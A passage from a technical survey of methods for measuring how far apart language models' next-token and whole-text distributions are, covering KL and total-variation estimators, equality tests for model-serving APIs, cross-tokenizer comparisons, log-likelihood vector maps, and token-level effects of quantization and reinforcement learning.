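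The gain was smaller on real text. Amini and colleagues used 512 prompts to compare a GPT-2 model before and after training it to write favourable film reviews. Both estimators averaged 6.76 nats. With one text per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain estimator and 0.11 for the Rao–Blackwellized one. The plain estimator would need about twice as many samples to match that. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator takes little extra computation, because a model produces its full next-token distribution at every step anyway, but it requires access to that distribution.

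A third estimator, popular in software for training chatbots, adds Q(text)/P(text) − 1 to each log-ratio. This term averages zero in theory and makes every estimate non-negative. In the same test, this estimator gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because the ratio becomes very large for the occasional text that is much more probable under the original model.

Total variation between whole texts is harder to estimate because it has no chain rule. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, worked out how many queries an estimate needs, where each query returns information about one model's next token after a given text. If the models return full probabilities, the researcher samples texts from P and averages max(0, 1 − Q(text)/P(text)). Each value lies between 0 and 1, so a few extreme texts can't dominate the average. 600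 texts, whatever their length, are enough to get within 0.05 of the true distance with 90% probability.

In general, for texts of n tokens and an error of at most ε, the number of queries grows in proportion to:

- n/ε² with exact probabilities. No method can do better than this, apart from a constant factor.
- n²K/ε² with sampled tokens only, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any position.
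- (n + n²σ²)/ε² with probabilities that vary between runs by a relative error σ, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

For 500-token texts and top-20 sampling, the formula for sampled tokens gives a value about 10,000 times as large as the formula for exact probabilities. The best method for sampled tokens may need less than its formula gives, because the proven minimum grows with n rather than n².

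Price and colleagues applied their method to vLLM and SGLang, another program for serving models, using identical Qwen3-0.6B weights and top-20 sampling. For 500-token texts, total variation was 0.586, so an ideal judge shown a single text could identify its source correctly 79% of the time. About half of this distance came from texts containing a token that one program's top 20 left out, and even one such text makes the KL divergence infinite.

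The result depended heavily on how the researchers computed the probabilities. It was 0.586 with batches of 512, the size the programs had used to write the texts, but rescoring the same texts gave 0.363 in batches of 256 and 0.423 in batches of 1,024. The researchers replayed each text through the generation code, forcing it to choose the recorded token at every step. They avoided the programs' own functions for scoring existing text because those run different code from generation.

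Random variation between runs inflates the estimate, so even a model compared with itself appears to differ. Averaging repeated queries for the same position reduces this error. When Price and colleagues compared two attention settings that turned out to use the same kernel, the estimated distance kept falling as they added repeats. For two different kernels, it settled at a positive value.

### With text from one model and probabilities from the other

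Often a researcher can run a reference model locally but sees only text from an online service that is supposed to offer the same model. Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues proposed the rank-based uniformity test for this case in 2025. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DiFR*, the researcher collects one completion from the service and typically 100 from the reference model for each prompt. The researcher scores each completion using the ranks of its tokens in the reference model's predictions, then finds where the service's score falls among the reference scores.

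If the two models are the same, the service's score is equally likely to fall at any position from lowest to highest, so its positions over many prompts should be spread evenly. A service that sampled at a higher temperature would choose low-ranked tokens more often, so its positions would bunch at one end. The test can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same.

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, gets more information from each token when the service shares its random seed. Many programs sample by adding a random number to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the service's model and the reference model add the same random numbers, so they choose different tokens only if their logits differ. More than 98% of tokens matched between correct runs. In tests on three models, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit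 copy from the original almost perfectly.

Without a shared seed, the researcher can use the average log-loss of the service's text under the reference model, but this requires roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens as the seed-based score to detect some changes, including quantization. Hardware differences limit both methods. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the seed-based score was unreliable at detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the correct runs came from a mix of processors, but became reliable within a few thousand tokens when the processors matched.

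### With text alone

If neither model's probabilities are available, a researcher can still collect texts from both and test whether they come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two completions by counting the positions where they have the same token. Statisticians call such a similarity function a kernel, which has nothing to do with the kernels that run on processors. The test statistic is

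(average similarity within the first group) + (average similarity within the second group) − 2 × (average similarity between groups)

Suppose one model wrote "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and another wrote "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two texts from each model match at two positions. The four pairs between models match at 0.5 positions on average, so the statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

To judge whether 3 is unusually large, the permutation step divides the four texts into two groups in every possible way, regardless of which model wrote them, and recomputes the statistic each time. The three divisions give 3, 0 and −3. The real division gives the highest value, but that would happen one time in three by chance, so four texts are too few to show that the models differ. With hundreds of texts, the program tries a large random sample of divisions instead of all of them.

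This kernel compares texts one position at a time, so it misses some differences no matter how many texts are sampled. For example, if one model writes "red car" and "blue bus" equally often, and the other writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often, both models use each word at the same rate in each position, so the expected statistic is zero. Kernels that compare complete texts or all their fragments can eventually detect any difference, but they needed more samples in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

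Those experiments used five Mistral and Llama models, 25 prompts and completions of up to 50 tokens. The altered versions were quantized, ran at lower precision or had a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With about 10 samples per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing FP16 from FP32. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services offering Llama models and flagged 11 as different from the weights that Meta had published.

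The test detected quantization much less well in later experiments. On smaller models, Cai and colleagues found that its power against quantized copies stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which it flags identical models. Gao and colleagues' median power also covered watermarks, so it doesn't measure power against quantization alone. Cai and colleagues also note that different serving software can produce a large test statistic even for the right model.

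Asking for greedy output doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to services offering Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and compared the greedy answers with those from their own copies, and none matched exactly.

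## Models with different vocabularies, and distances among many models

Total variation, KL divergence and the flip rate compare two probabilities for the same token at the same position. Models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, so their tokens and positions don't correspond.

Suppose two models continue "He bought a", and the only possible next words are "notebook", "note", "novel" and "pen". The first model's vocabulary has a token for each word. The second model has no token for "notebook" and writes it as "note" followed by "book".

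| Next token | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| notebook | 0.36 | not in vocabulary |
| note | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| novel | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| pen | 0.30 | 0.30 |

After "note", the second model gives "book" a probability of 0.75. It therefore gives "notebook" a probability of 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.36 and "note" alone a probability of 0.12. The first model makes identical predictions about the text, but a token-by-token comparison makes the two look quite different. The first model's top token is "notebook" and the second's is "note", so the position counts as a flip. Total variation over the combined vocabulary is 0.36, and the KL divergence from the first model to the second is infinite. If the next word is "notebook", the log-loss is 1.02 nats per token for the first model and 0.51 for the second, because the second spreads the same total over two tokens. Every later word is also one position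 further along in the second model's sequence.

### Bits per byte

The simplest fix is to add up the log-loss over a whole text and divide the total by the text's length in bytes, the units computers use to store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, and most Chinese characters take three.

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / (number of bytes)

Both models have a total log-loss of 1.02 nats (1.47 bits) on the eight bytes of "notebook", or 0.18 bits per byte.

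Computing bits per byte takes one pass per model. The result is slightly inexact because it counts only one way of splitting the text into tokens. A model with a "notebook" token could also produce the same letters as "note" and "book", so the true probability of the text is a little higher than the formula gives. A more serious limitation is that bits per byte, like any log-loss, compares each model with the text and not with the other model.

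### Probabilities for the next byte

A finer method converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, which has the same 256 possible values for every model. After the letters "no", the first model gives words that continue with "t" a total probability of 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 and "novel" 0.22, so the probability of "t" is 0.48/0.70, or 69%, the same as in the second model. After "note", both models give "b" a probability of 75%. The two models agree at every byte, and all the measures of distance between distributions can be used again. By the chain rule, the KL divergences at successive bytes add up to the divergence between whole texts.

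In general, the probability of the next byte is

P(text starts with the bytes so far plus this one) / P(text starts with the bytes so far)

Each of these two probabilities is a sum over all token sequences that cover the given bytes, including sequences whose last token runs past the end. The result is exact if the sum includes every such sequence. This requires extra runs of the model, because the last token could have started at several earlier points, and each starting point requires a different split of the text. If tokens can be up to 20 bytes long, there may be 20 starting points to check. Programs can shorten the sum by counting only the splits that the tokenizer would make, but this introduces a small error.

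Phan and colleagues (2025) worked out such conversions for bytes, and Pimentel and Meister (2024) did so for words. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) suggest using these conversions to extend their per-token comparison to models with different tokenizers.

### Translating one vocabulary into another

A third repair is to rewrite one model's next-token distribution in the other model's vocabulary. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this to train a small student model on the probabilities of a larger teacher with a different tokenizer. The method matches each teacher token to the longest student token that the teacher token begins with, then adds up the probabilities of all teacher tokens matched to the same student token. Any probability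 without a match goes into a separate entry, so the total remains 1.

If the first model in the example is the teacher, "notebook" and "note" both lead to "note", which receives 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. The result is exactly the second model's distribution. At the position after "note", the method keeps only the teacher tokens that begin with "note" and rescales their probabilities. "Book" receives 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and the other 0.25 goes into the separate entry.

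Translation in the other direction is harder. None of the second model's tokens begins with all eight letters of "notebook", so the basic rule gives "notebook" no probability. When the text contains the word, the method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens the second model uses to spell it, 0.48 × 0.75, and moves that 0.36 from "note" to "notebook". This is a lower bound, since the model might also produce the same letters with a different sequence of tokens. In one of the pairs that Wang and colleagues studied, the marker that ends a model's reasoning is one token for the student and three for the teacher. Without the correction, training would have taught the student not to end its reasoning.

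The method needs the teacher's full distribution, but the program matches the two vocabularies only once. Wang and colleagues found the basic translation exact at more than 99% of positions, on the assumption that the student's tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits. Common tokenizers usually do this, but not always. An older method sorts both distributions by probability and compares them rank by rank, ignoring which token has each probability. It would give a distance of zero between A = (0.41, 0.39, 0.15, 0.05) and B = (0.39, 0.41, 0.15, 0.05), and between two models that gave the same probabilities to unrelated words.

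Even an exact translation can carry over effects of the teacher's tokenizer. In code, tokenizers group runs of spaces differently, and the translated distribution reflects the teacher's grouping. Wang and colleagues leave out positions where the student's token consists only of spaces or tabs, about 3.5% of the aligned positions in code. For one pair of models, including them reduced the share of programming problems solved from 49% to 9%. Anyone using the method to compare models would have the same reason to leave these positions out.

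### Log-likelihood vectors

Byte-level conversion and vocabulary translation compare two models at a time, so comparing every pair among a thousand models would take about half a million comparisons. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* describes a method that needs only one set of runs per model. Each of 1,018 models scored the same 10,000 texts, which averaged 972 bytes. The texts came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and other material. A model's log-likelihood vector is the list of log-probabilities it assigns to these texts. Each log-probability is for a whole text, so the models don't need a common vocabulary. Scoring the texts took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters.

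The vectors form a table with one row per model and one column per text. The method centres the table twice, first by subtracting each model's average from its row, then by subtracting each column's average from the column. The estimate for two models is then

KL ≈ (squared distance between their rows) / 2N

where N is the number of texts. Here is a small example with three models and three texts of 200 bytes each, with log-probabilities in nats:

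| | Recipe | News | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −100 | −120 | −140 | −120 |
| Model 2 | −102 | −122 | −142 | −122 |
| Model 3 | −103 | −120 | −137 | −120 |

Subtracting each model's average leaves (20, 0, −20) for models 1 and 2 and (17, 0, −17) for model 3. Subtracting the column averages of 19, 0 and −19 then leaves (1, 0, −1) for models 1 and 2 and (−2, 0, 2) for model 3. The squared distance between models 1 and 3 is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, so the estimated KL divergence is 18/6 = 3 nats per text, or 0.022 bits per byte. Models 1 and 3 have the same average log-probability, so comparing their bits per byte would not have distinguished them.

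The second centring subtracts the same numbers from every row, so it moves the origin to the average model without changing any distances. The first centring reduces the distance between models 1 and 2 to zero by removing the constant gap of 2 nats between them.

### Why squared distance estimates KL divergence

Let r(x) = ln P(x) − ln Q(x) be the difference between two models' log-probabilities for a text x. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of r over texts written by P. Since Q(x) = P(x)e^(−r(x)) and Q's probabilities add up to 1, the average of e^(−r) over P's texts must be 1. For small r, e^(−r) is approximately 1 − r + r²/2, so

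average of r ≈ ½ × average of r²

The left side is the KL divergence. It is of the same order as r², so its own square is negligible, and the average of r² is nearly the same as the variance of r. If the test texts come from a source close to both models, the variance on those texts is also nearly the same as on P's texts. This gives

KL(P ‖ Q) ≈ ½ Var(r)

and the squared distance divided by N is this variance, computed from the sample. The formula is the whole-text counterpart of the one for small changes in logits. It is symmetric, although KL divergence is not, because the two directions differ only in terms that the approximation drops.

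Models 1 and 2 can't differ by the same factor on every possible text, since each model's probabilities over all texts must add up to 1. Model 2 must give the missing probability to texts outside the sample, and a distance computed from the sample can't detect that.

A more common problem is that r isn't small. A divergence of 0.1 bits per byte is 67 nats over a 972-byte text, which by the formula implies differences with a standard deviation of about 12 nats. The expansion of e^(−r) is useless for differences that large. The estimate can still work because r is a sum over tokens, and the two models may be close enough on most individual tokens for the approximation to hold. If the differences at separate tokens are unrelated, their variances add over the text, as the KL divergences do.

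This second argument fails when one model has a larger advantage on some texts than on others, because differences within a text then tend to point the same way. Their contribution to the variance grows with the square of the text's length, while KL divergence grows only in proportion to the length, so the estimate is too high.

The published tests don't show how accurate the estimate's scale is, because they report correlations, which would be the same if every estimate were five times too large. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, a token-level form of the estimate had a correlation of 0.89 with the exact sum of per-token KL divergences across texts. Across pairs of 287 models with the same tokenizer, the whole-text estimate had a correlation of 0.90 with a substitute for KL divergence that was itself computed from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.

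The method finds sensible neighbours. The closest model to Llama 3 8B was another upload of it, at 0.003 nats per text. The closest to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model was the same developer's 16-billion-parameter base model, at 0.19 bits per byte, even though the larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The smaller model's own chat version was further away, at 0.36 bits per byte. The vectors also predicted models' average scores on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.98, though this is easier when the models used to fit the prediction include close relatives of the tested models.

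### Answers to prompts

Scoring passages from the Pile shows how models predict documents, but most people use models to answer requests. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) therefore replaces the passages with pairs of prompts and answers. Each number in a model's vector is the log-probability of a fixed answer given its prompt. The same formula estimates the KL divergence between two models' answer distributions, averaged over prompts. The main map covers 552 models and uses 10,000 pairs from Tulu 3, an open dataset for training assistants.

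Oyama and colleagues also tested the estimate against sampled answers. They had eight models each answer 10,000 prompts, then used the log-ratios on those answers to make a Monte Carlo estimate of KL divergence for each pair. The rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.94, and it was 0.83 with 24 models and 1,000 prompts. The vectors in the eight-model test used answers the models had just written, not the ready-made answers behind the map, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the map itself works. Like the earlier correlations, these show that the method puts pairs in roughly the right order, but not that the values are right.

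Because the answers are fixed, researchers can compare a model with itself under two prompts. Oyama and colleagues repeated each prompt, added "Let's think step by step.", or did both. The sum of the changes in a model's vector from the two separate edits predicted the change from both edits well. The median error was 6% of the model's distance from the average model under the original prompts.

They also subtracted the log-probability of each answer without its prompt, to measure how much the prompt helps the model predict the answer. After another developer trained Qwen2.5-7B on Tulu 3, this gain rose from 78.5 to 84.3 nats on Tulu 3 pairs and fell from 52.9 to 46.7 on pairs from a different dataset. The same pattern appeared in the other three pairs of models they examined.

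The most useful result on the accuracy of the distances is that the variance of the log-ratio over all prompt–answer pairs exactly equals the average variance within a prompt plus the variance, between prompts, of the average log-ratio. Only the first part corresponds to KL divergence. The second is negligible when the models are very close, but can otherwise inflate the estimate.

### A scale for comparing models

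Kishino and colleagues used log-likelihood vectors on the same 10,000 Pile texts to compare many kinds of model pairs. Their medians, in bits per byte, were:

| Models compared | Median KL |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps of training | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
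| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Different sizes | 0.48 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

The checkpoints and sizes come from Pythia, a family of open models made for studying training, and the seeds come from its 410-million-parameter version. The sizes range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the distances between models of different sizes range from 0.15 to 1.7. Distances in some of the other groups vary even more. For fine-tuning, the mean distance was 1.5, nearly four times the median. For comparison, the best model's log-loss on these texts was about 0.71 bits per byte, which Kishino and colleagues use as an estimate of the texts' entropy.

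The scale is stable within the Pile. When Kishino and colleagues drew a new random sample of texts, the distances between checkpoints of one model had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals. They did not test other kinds of text. The distances also revealed two faulty training runs among the nine extra seeds. Both were much further from the rest and had sudden jumps in loss during training, so the 0.12 figure excludes them.

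The upper end of the scale is less trustworthy. When models are close enough for the formula to hold, the square root of KL divergence behaves like an ordinary distance, so two models 2.2 bits per byte apart can't both be within 0.55 bits per byte of the source of the texts. At least one would need a log-loss of about 1.3 bits per byte, nearly twice the best model's, so the pair doesn't meet the formula's requirement that both models be close to the source.

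The squared distances between model sizes suggest one reason for the inflated estimate. They are 0.28, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.21 for the four steps from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If each step changed the vector in an unrelated direction, the squared distance across the whole range would be their sum, 0.85, but it is 1.7. The steps must point partly the same way, which makes the estimate too high, probably because each larger model improves most on the same texts.

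### How seeds diverge during training

Two models that differ only in random seed have different starting parameters and see the training data in a different order. One might expect them to grow steadily more alike as both learn the same language. Fehlauer and colleagues tested this with five seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the models share a vocabulary, so they could compute exact KL divergences at each token. They averaged over 4,662 tokens of held-out text and found four phases:

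1. Until about step 16, every model gives nearly equal probability to all tokens, so the seeds are similar.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is, and the seeds quickly become more alike.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, the models begin to use the preceding text. Each does so in its own way, and the seeds move sharply apart.
4. After step 2,000, the seeds slowly converge again. This phase begins at about the time when models develop induction heads, attention components that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

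Log-loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models were getting better at predicting the text even as their predictions diverged. In the last phase, larger models converged faster. The smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the learning rate was still rising during the early steps, which may have affected the timing of the phases.

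The seeds agreed best on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens they finished further apart than before training, when their predictions were all close to uniform. The phases also appeared when Pythia models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The last two phases appeared in a family of BERT models, which fill in missing words. The earlier phases couldn't be checked there because no early checkpoints exist.

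Earlier studies compared models trained with different random seeds by the correlation between their log-losses, which can understate or overstate how similar two models are. Two untrained models have almost the same distribution, but the small random variations in their predictions are uncorrelated. Two models that predict only from word frequencies and differ in temperature have a correlation near 1, though their distributions may be far apart.

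Late in training, a model's outputs change much less than its parameters do. Kishino and colleagues followed Pythia models for 10,000 steps from step 120,000. The squared distance between parameters grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. KL divergence grew as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the model's size. At a power of 0.2, ten times as many steps would multiply the KL divergence by only 1.6. One reason is that many sets of parameters produce the same predictions. For example, reordering a layer's internal units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the output.

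### Why quantization looks so large

The scale's figures for quantization, 0.44 and 0.49 bits per byte, are hard to reconcile with per-token measurements. Most of Felicio's copies with 4 or more bits per parameter had a KL divergence below 0.25 nats per token, which is 0.09 bits per byte at about four bytes per token. One 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a reported KL divergence of 0.017 nats per token, or 0.006 bits per byte, about 1/80 of the scale's median.

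The figures are also odd compared with other results from the vector method. They would put an 8-bit copy further from its original than a typical fine-tuned version is, and almost four times as far as a model trained from scratch with a different seed. For comparison, Llama 3 8B has ten neighbours within 0.33 bits per byte, most of them fine-tuned versions.

Some of the gap could be real, because Kishino and colleagues quantized 50 popular models with one software library, bitsandbytes, while the per-token studies used other methods, models and texts. The two estimates also measure different things. The per-token figure compares full distributions at each position and averages the results. The vector estimate uses only the total log-probability of each text, and depends on how much the difference between the two models' totals varies from text to text.

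Suppose a copy has a KL divergence of 0.017 nats per token on texts of 243 tokens, and its log-loss is higher than the original's by an amount that varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats per token. The total difference for a text then has a standard deviation of about 12 nats. Half the variance is 74 nats, which adds 0.11 bits per byte to a true divergence of 0.006. Oyama and colleagues' identity separates out this same between-group variance for prompts. This variance could explain much of the gap for a rough copy. To reach 0.49 bits per byte, however, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.105 nats per token, which seems too large for a copy this close.

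Models trained with different random seeds provide a weak check on this explanation. Two such models of equal quality should have little systematic advantage over each other on particular texts, so the two kinds of estimate should agree. When Fehlauer and colleagues rank tokens by the KL divergence between seeds, tokens in the middle of the ranking have a divergence of about 0.41. That is 0.15 bits per byte if the unit is nats and 0.10 if it is bits, close to the scale's 0.12. The match is rough because a middle value isn't an average and the ranking doesn't give the model's size.

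A few extreme texts could also produce the result, because the method squares the differences. If 100 of the 10,000 texts each shifted by 260 nats and the rest didn't shift, the estimate would be about 0.49 bits per byte. For the comparisons between Pythia checkpoints, Kishino and colleagues removed 300 texts with erratic scores, such as long strings of repeated symbols. They don't mention doing this for quantization. The method replaces the lowest 2% of log-probabilities with a cut-off value, which limits extreme shifts but doesn't rule them out.

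Neither explanation easily accounts for how close the 8-bit and 4-bit results are. Four bits allow only 16 levels and eight allow 256, so 4-bit rounding should introduce much larger errors. The two methods differ in other ways, but medians of 0.44 and 0.49 suggest that most of the distance comes from something they share. The changes caused by 8-bit quantization were also nearly parallel across models in the same family. Their average cosine similarity was 0.98 within Llama 2, 0.91 within Llama 3 and 0.96 within Mistral, compared with 0.67 for models picked at random. Kishino and colleagues conclude that quantization changes models in a structured way rather than adding random noise, but a difference in software or number format between the original and quantized runs could produce the same pattern.

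Two measurements would help separate these possibilities. Running the original models through the same library with rounding switched off would show how much of the distance comes from the set-up. Computing exact per-token KL divergences for the same copies on the same 10,000 texts would show how much comes from the vector method. Without these measurements, the two quantization medians are poor evidence of how much compression changes a model's next-token distributions.

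## Where two models differ, token by token

A distance averaged over a text doesn't show where in the text the models differ. A few large differences can give the same average as many small ones. Differences in log-loss can also cancel, because they can be positive or negative. If one model's log-loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's on names and 0.1 nats higher on closing brackets, the average difference over equal numbers of these tokens is zero. Comparing the models at each position avoids both problems.

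### The distribution of losses

Even a single model's log-loss varies greatly from token to token. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained a 34-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of stories in simple English. Half of the test tokens had a log-loss below 0.61 nats, but 5% had one above 5.57, which pulled the mean up to 1.44.

They then used this model as the teacher for four students of the same design and size. One student learned from the teacher's full next-token distribution. The other three learned only from its 40, 15 or 5 most probable tokens, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Another language model rated 200 story continuations from each student from 1 to 5.

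| Student learned from | Mean log-loss | Median | 95th percentile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Top 40 tokens | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Top 15 tokens | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Top 5 tokens | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student has the worst mean log-loss of the four and the best median. Its training did not reward keeping any probability on unlikely tokens, so its log-loss is lower on typical tokens and much higher on surprising ones. The ratings rank the students in the same order as median log-loss, though the ratings span only 0.14 points.

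The median can mislead too, because overconfidence lowers it. Suppose a position has two possible tokens and the likelier one occurs 60% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a median log-loss of 0.51 nats and a mean of 0.67. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a median of 0.01 and a mean of 1.85. The second model's probabilities are much less accurate, but it almost always writes the likelier token, which may be what led to higher ratings.

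Guo and colleagues found that the mean and median log-loss also diverged during training. They taught 120 invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on reworded questions. Between the 5th and 12th passes through the training data, the mean log-loss rose by 60% while the median stayed close to zero. The share of wrong answers under greedy decoding rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%.

The mean and the median favoured the same model in 96% of pairs of story models that differed only in size, learning rate or length of training, but in only 51% of pairs among the teacher and its students at various stages of training. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting a few percentiles alongside the mean, which takes no extra work once a program has computed the loss on each token.

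Loss percentiles describe each model separately, so two models can have identical percentiles even if their high losses are on different tokens. Finding where the models differ requires comparing their predictions at each position.

### A base model and its reinforcement-trained versions

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the tokens of correct answers more probable. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured how many next-token distributions this changes. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, one with SimpleRL, which restricts changes fairly tightly, and one with DAPO, which allows larger changes.

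The trained versions wrote 32 answers to each problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained version and the base model was near zero at more than 98% of positions in these answers for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

These percentages depend partly on the researchers' choice to cut off each distribution at a top-p threshold of 0.7, the same setting they used for sampling, before comparing them. If both models give the same token more than 70% probability, only that token remains in each distribution, so the divergence is zero even if one model gives it 71% and the other 99%. When the researchers repeated the measurement on AIME 2025 with estimates of the full distributions, the great majority of positions still had almost no divergence.

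Changed positions were most common at the start of an answer, with a smaller increase near the end. The word at a position poorly predicted whether the position had changed. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences had low divergence.

About 70% of the positions with a divergence above 0.1 nats are flips, so top-token agreement detects most of the large changes. At the other 30% or so, the trained model's top token was also the base model's, so top-token agreement counts these positions as matches despite the large change in probabilities. For example, the distributions A = (0.41, 0.39, 0.15, 0.05) and C = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have the same top token, but their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.21 nats after the same top-p cut-off.

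Training mostly changed the order of tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At high-divergence positions, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare exceptions may still matter, since the DAPO model was more accurate and had more of them.

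Both trained versions started from the base model's parameters, so the differences must come from the further training. Finding out which part of the training was responsible requires comparing models whose training differs only in that part. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO and changed only the clipping limit, beyond which raising a token's probability in an update brings no extra reward. With a limit of 20%, fewer positions changed than with 28%, but the largest divergences were larger.

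They also compared the base model with a version trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. This version differed from the base model at many more positions, by larger amounts and throughout its answers. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of examples and training steps, supervised fine-tuning changed the 32-billion-parameter model's parameters 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did.

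Meng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't always change only a few positions. Their evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself keeps the changes few. The fine-tuned version learned from 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another developer's reasoning model, while reinforcement learning used the model's own answers. Learning another model's style may change many word choices whatever the training method. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers would be a fairer comparison.

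### Swapping tokens between the models

Counting changed positions doesn't show whether the changes matter, so Meng and colleagues tested their effect by swapping tokens between the models. They generated text with the base model and compared its distribution with the trained model's before every token. When the Jensen–Shannon divergence was above a threshold, they took that token from the trained model, then continued with the base model. They also ran the reverse experiment, generating text with the trained model and taking tokens from the base model at high-divergence positions.

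| Problems and training method | Swaps into base model's answers | Accuracy | Swaps into trained model's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 3.86% | 8.23% → over 25% | 5% | 25.52% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 7.8% | 8.23% → over 44% | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 1.53% | 5.3% → over 14% | 4.73% | 12.71% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 6.47% | 5% → over 33% | 9.89% | 32% → under 4.5% |

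In the first row, the swaps changed about 38 tokens per answer and tripled the base model's accuracy. The percentages leave out cases where both models drew the same token. With those included, the trained model chose 7.58% of the tokens in that experiment. On AIME 2025, the mixture with SimpleRL did slightly better than the trained model alone, though the difference may be due to chance.

The trained model contributed more than these tokens, because the procedure uses its distribution at every position to decide where to swap. If its tokens are used wherever the two models differ by more than the threshold, one would expect the result to resemble its own answers. The more informative finding is that the smaller differences hardly mattered, even in combination. They could have mattered, because KL divergences add up over a text. In the first row, about 900 positions per answer had no swap,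 and a KL divergence of 0.03 nats at each would total 27 nats.

The researchers also limited the number of swaps, after which the main model finished each answer alone. Accuracy changed gradually as they raised the limit, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. Meng and colleagues take this to mean that the gains come from many decision points. But each accuracy curve is an average over many answers, so it would also look smooth if every answer depended on one or two decisive tokens in different places.

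In the reverse experiment, most of the base model's tokens were reasonable choices, and many meant the same as the ones they replaced. Accuracy still fell to the base model's level or below. A reader comparing the two tokens at one of these positions would probably not guess that the choice mattered.

A further experiment gives weaker evidence that these positions matter. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, giving extra weight to tokens whose distributions were changing most. Average accuracy on three test sets was 45.1%, compared with 42.5% for ordinary training. But giving extra weight to the tokens whose distributions were changing least worked almost as well, at 44.9%.

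### A transformer and a hybrid

For a difference in architecture, the most detailed comparison is Li and Merrill's study of Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid, which combines attention with recurrent layers. At each position they calculated a paired loss gap:

gap = (transformer's log-loss) − (hybrid's log-loss) = ln (p_hybrid(x) / p_transformer(x))

where x is the token that actually came next. A positive gap favours the hybrid.

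Li and Merrill sorted the gaps by type of token in books, news, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, Python programs, and HTML and LaTeX files. The hybrid's average advantage was 0.0317 nats on a sample from six of these sources. In prose, the advantage was 0.0384 nats on content words, such as nouns, main verbs and adjectives, and 0.0238 nats on function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns.

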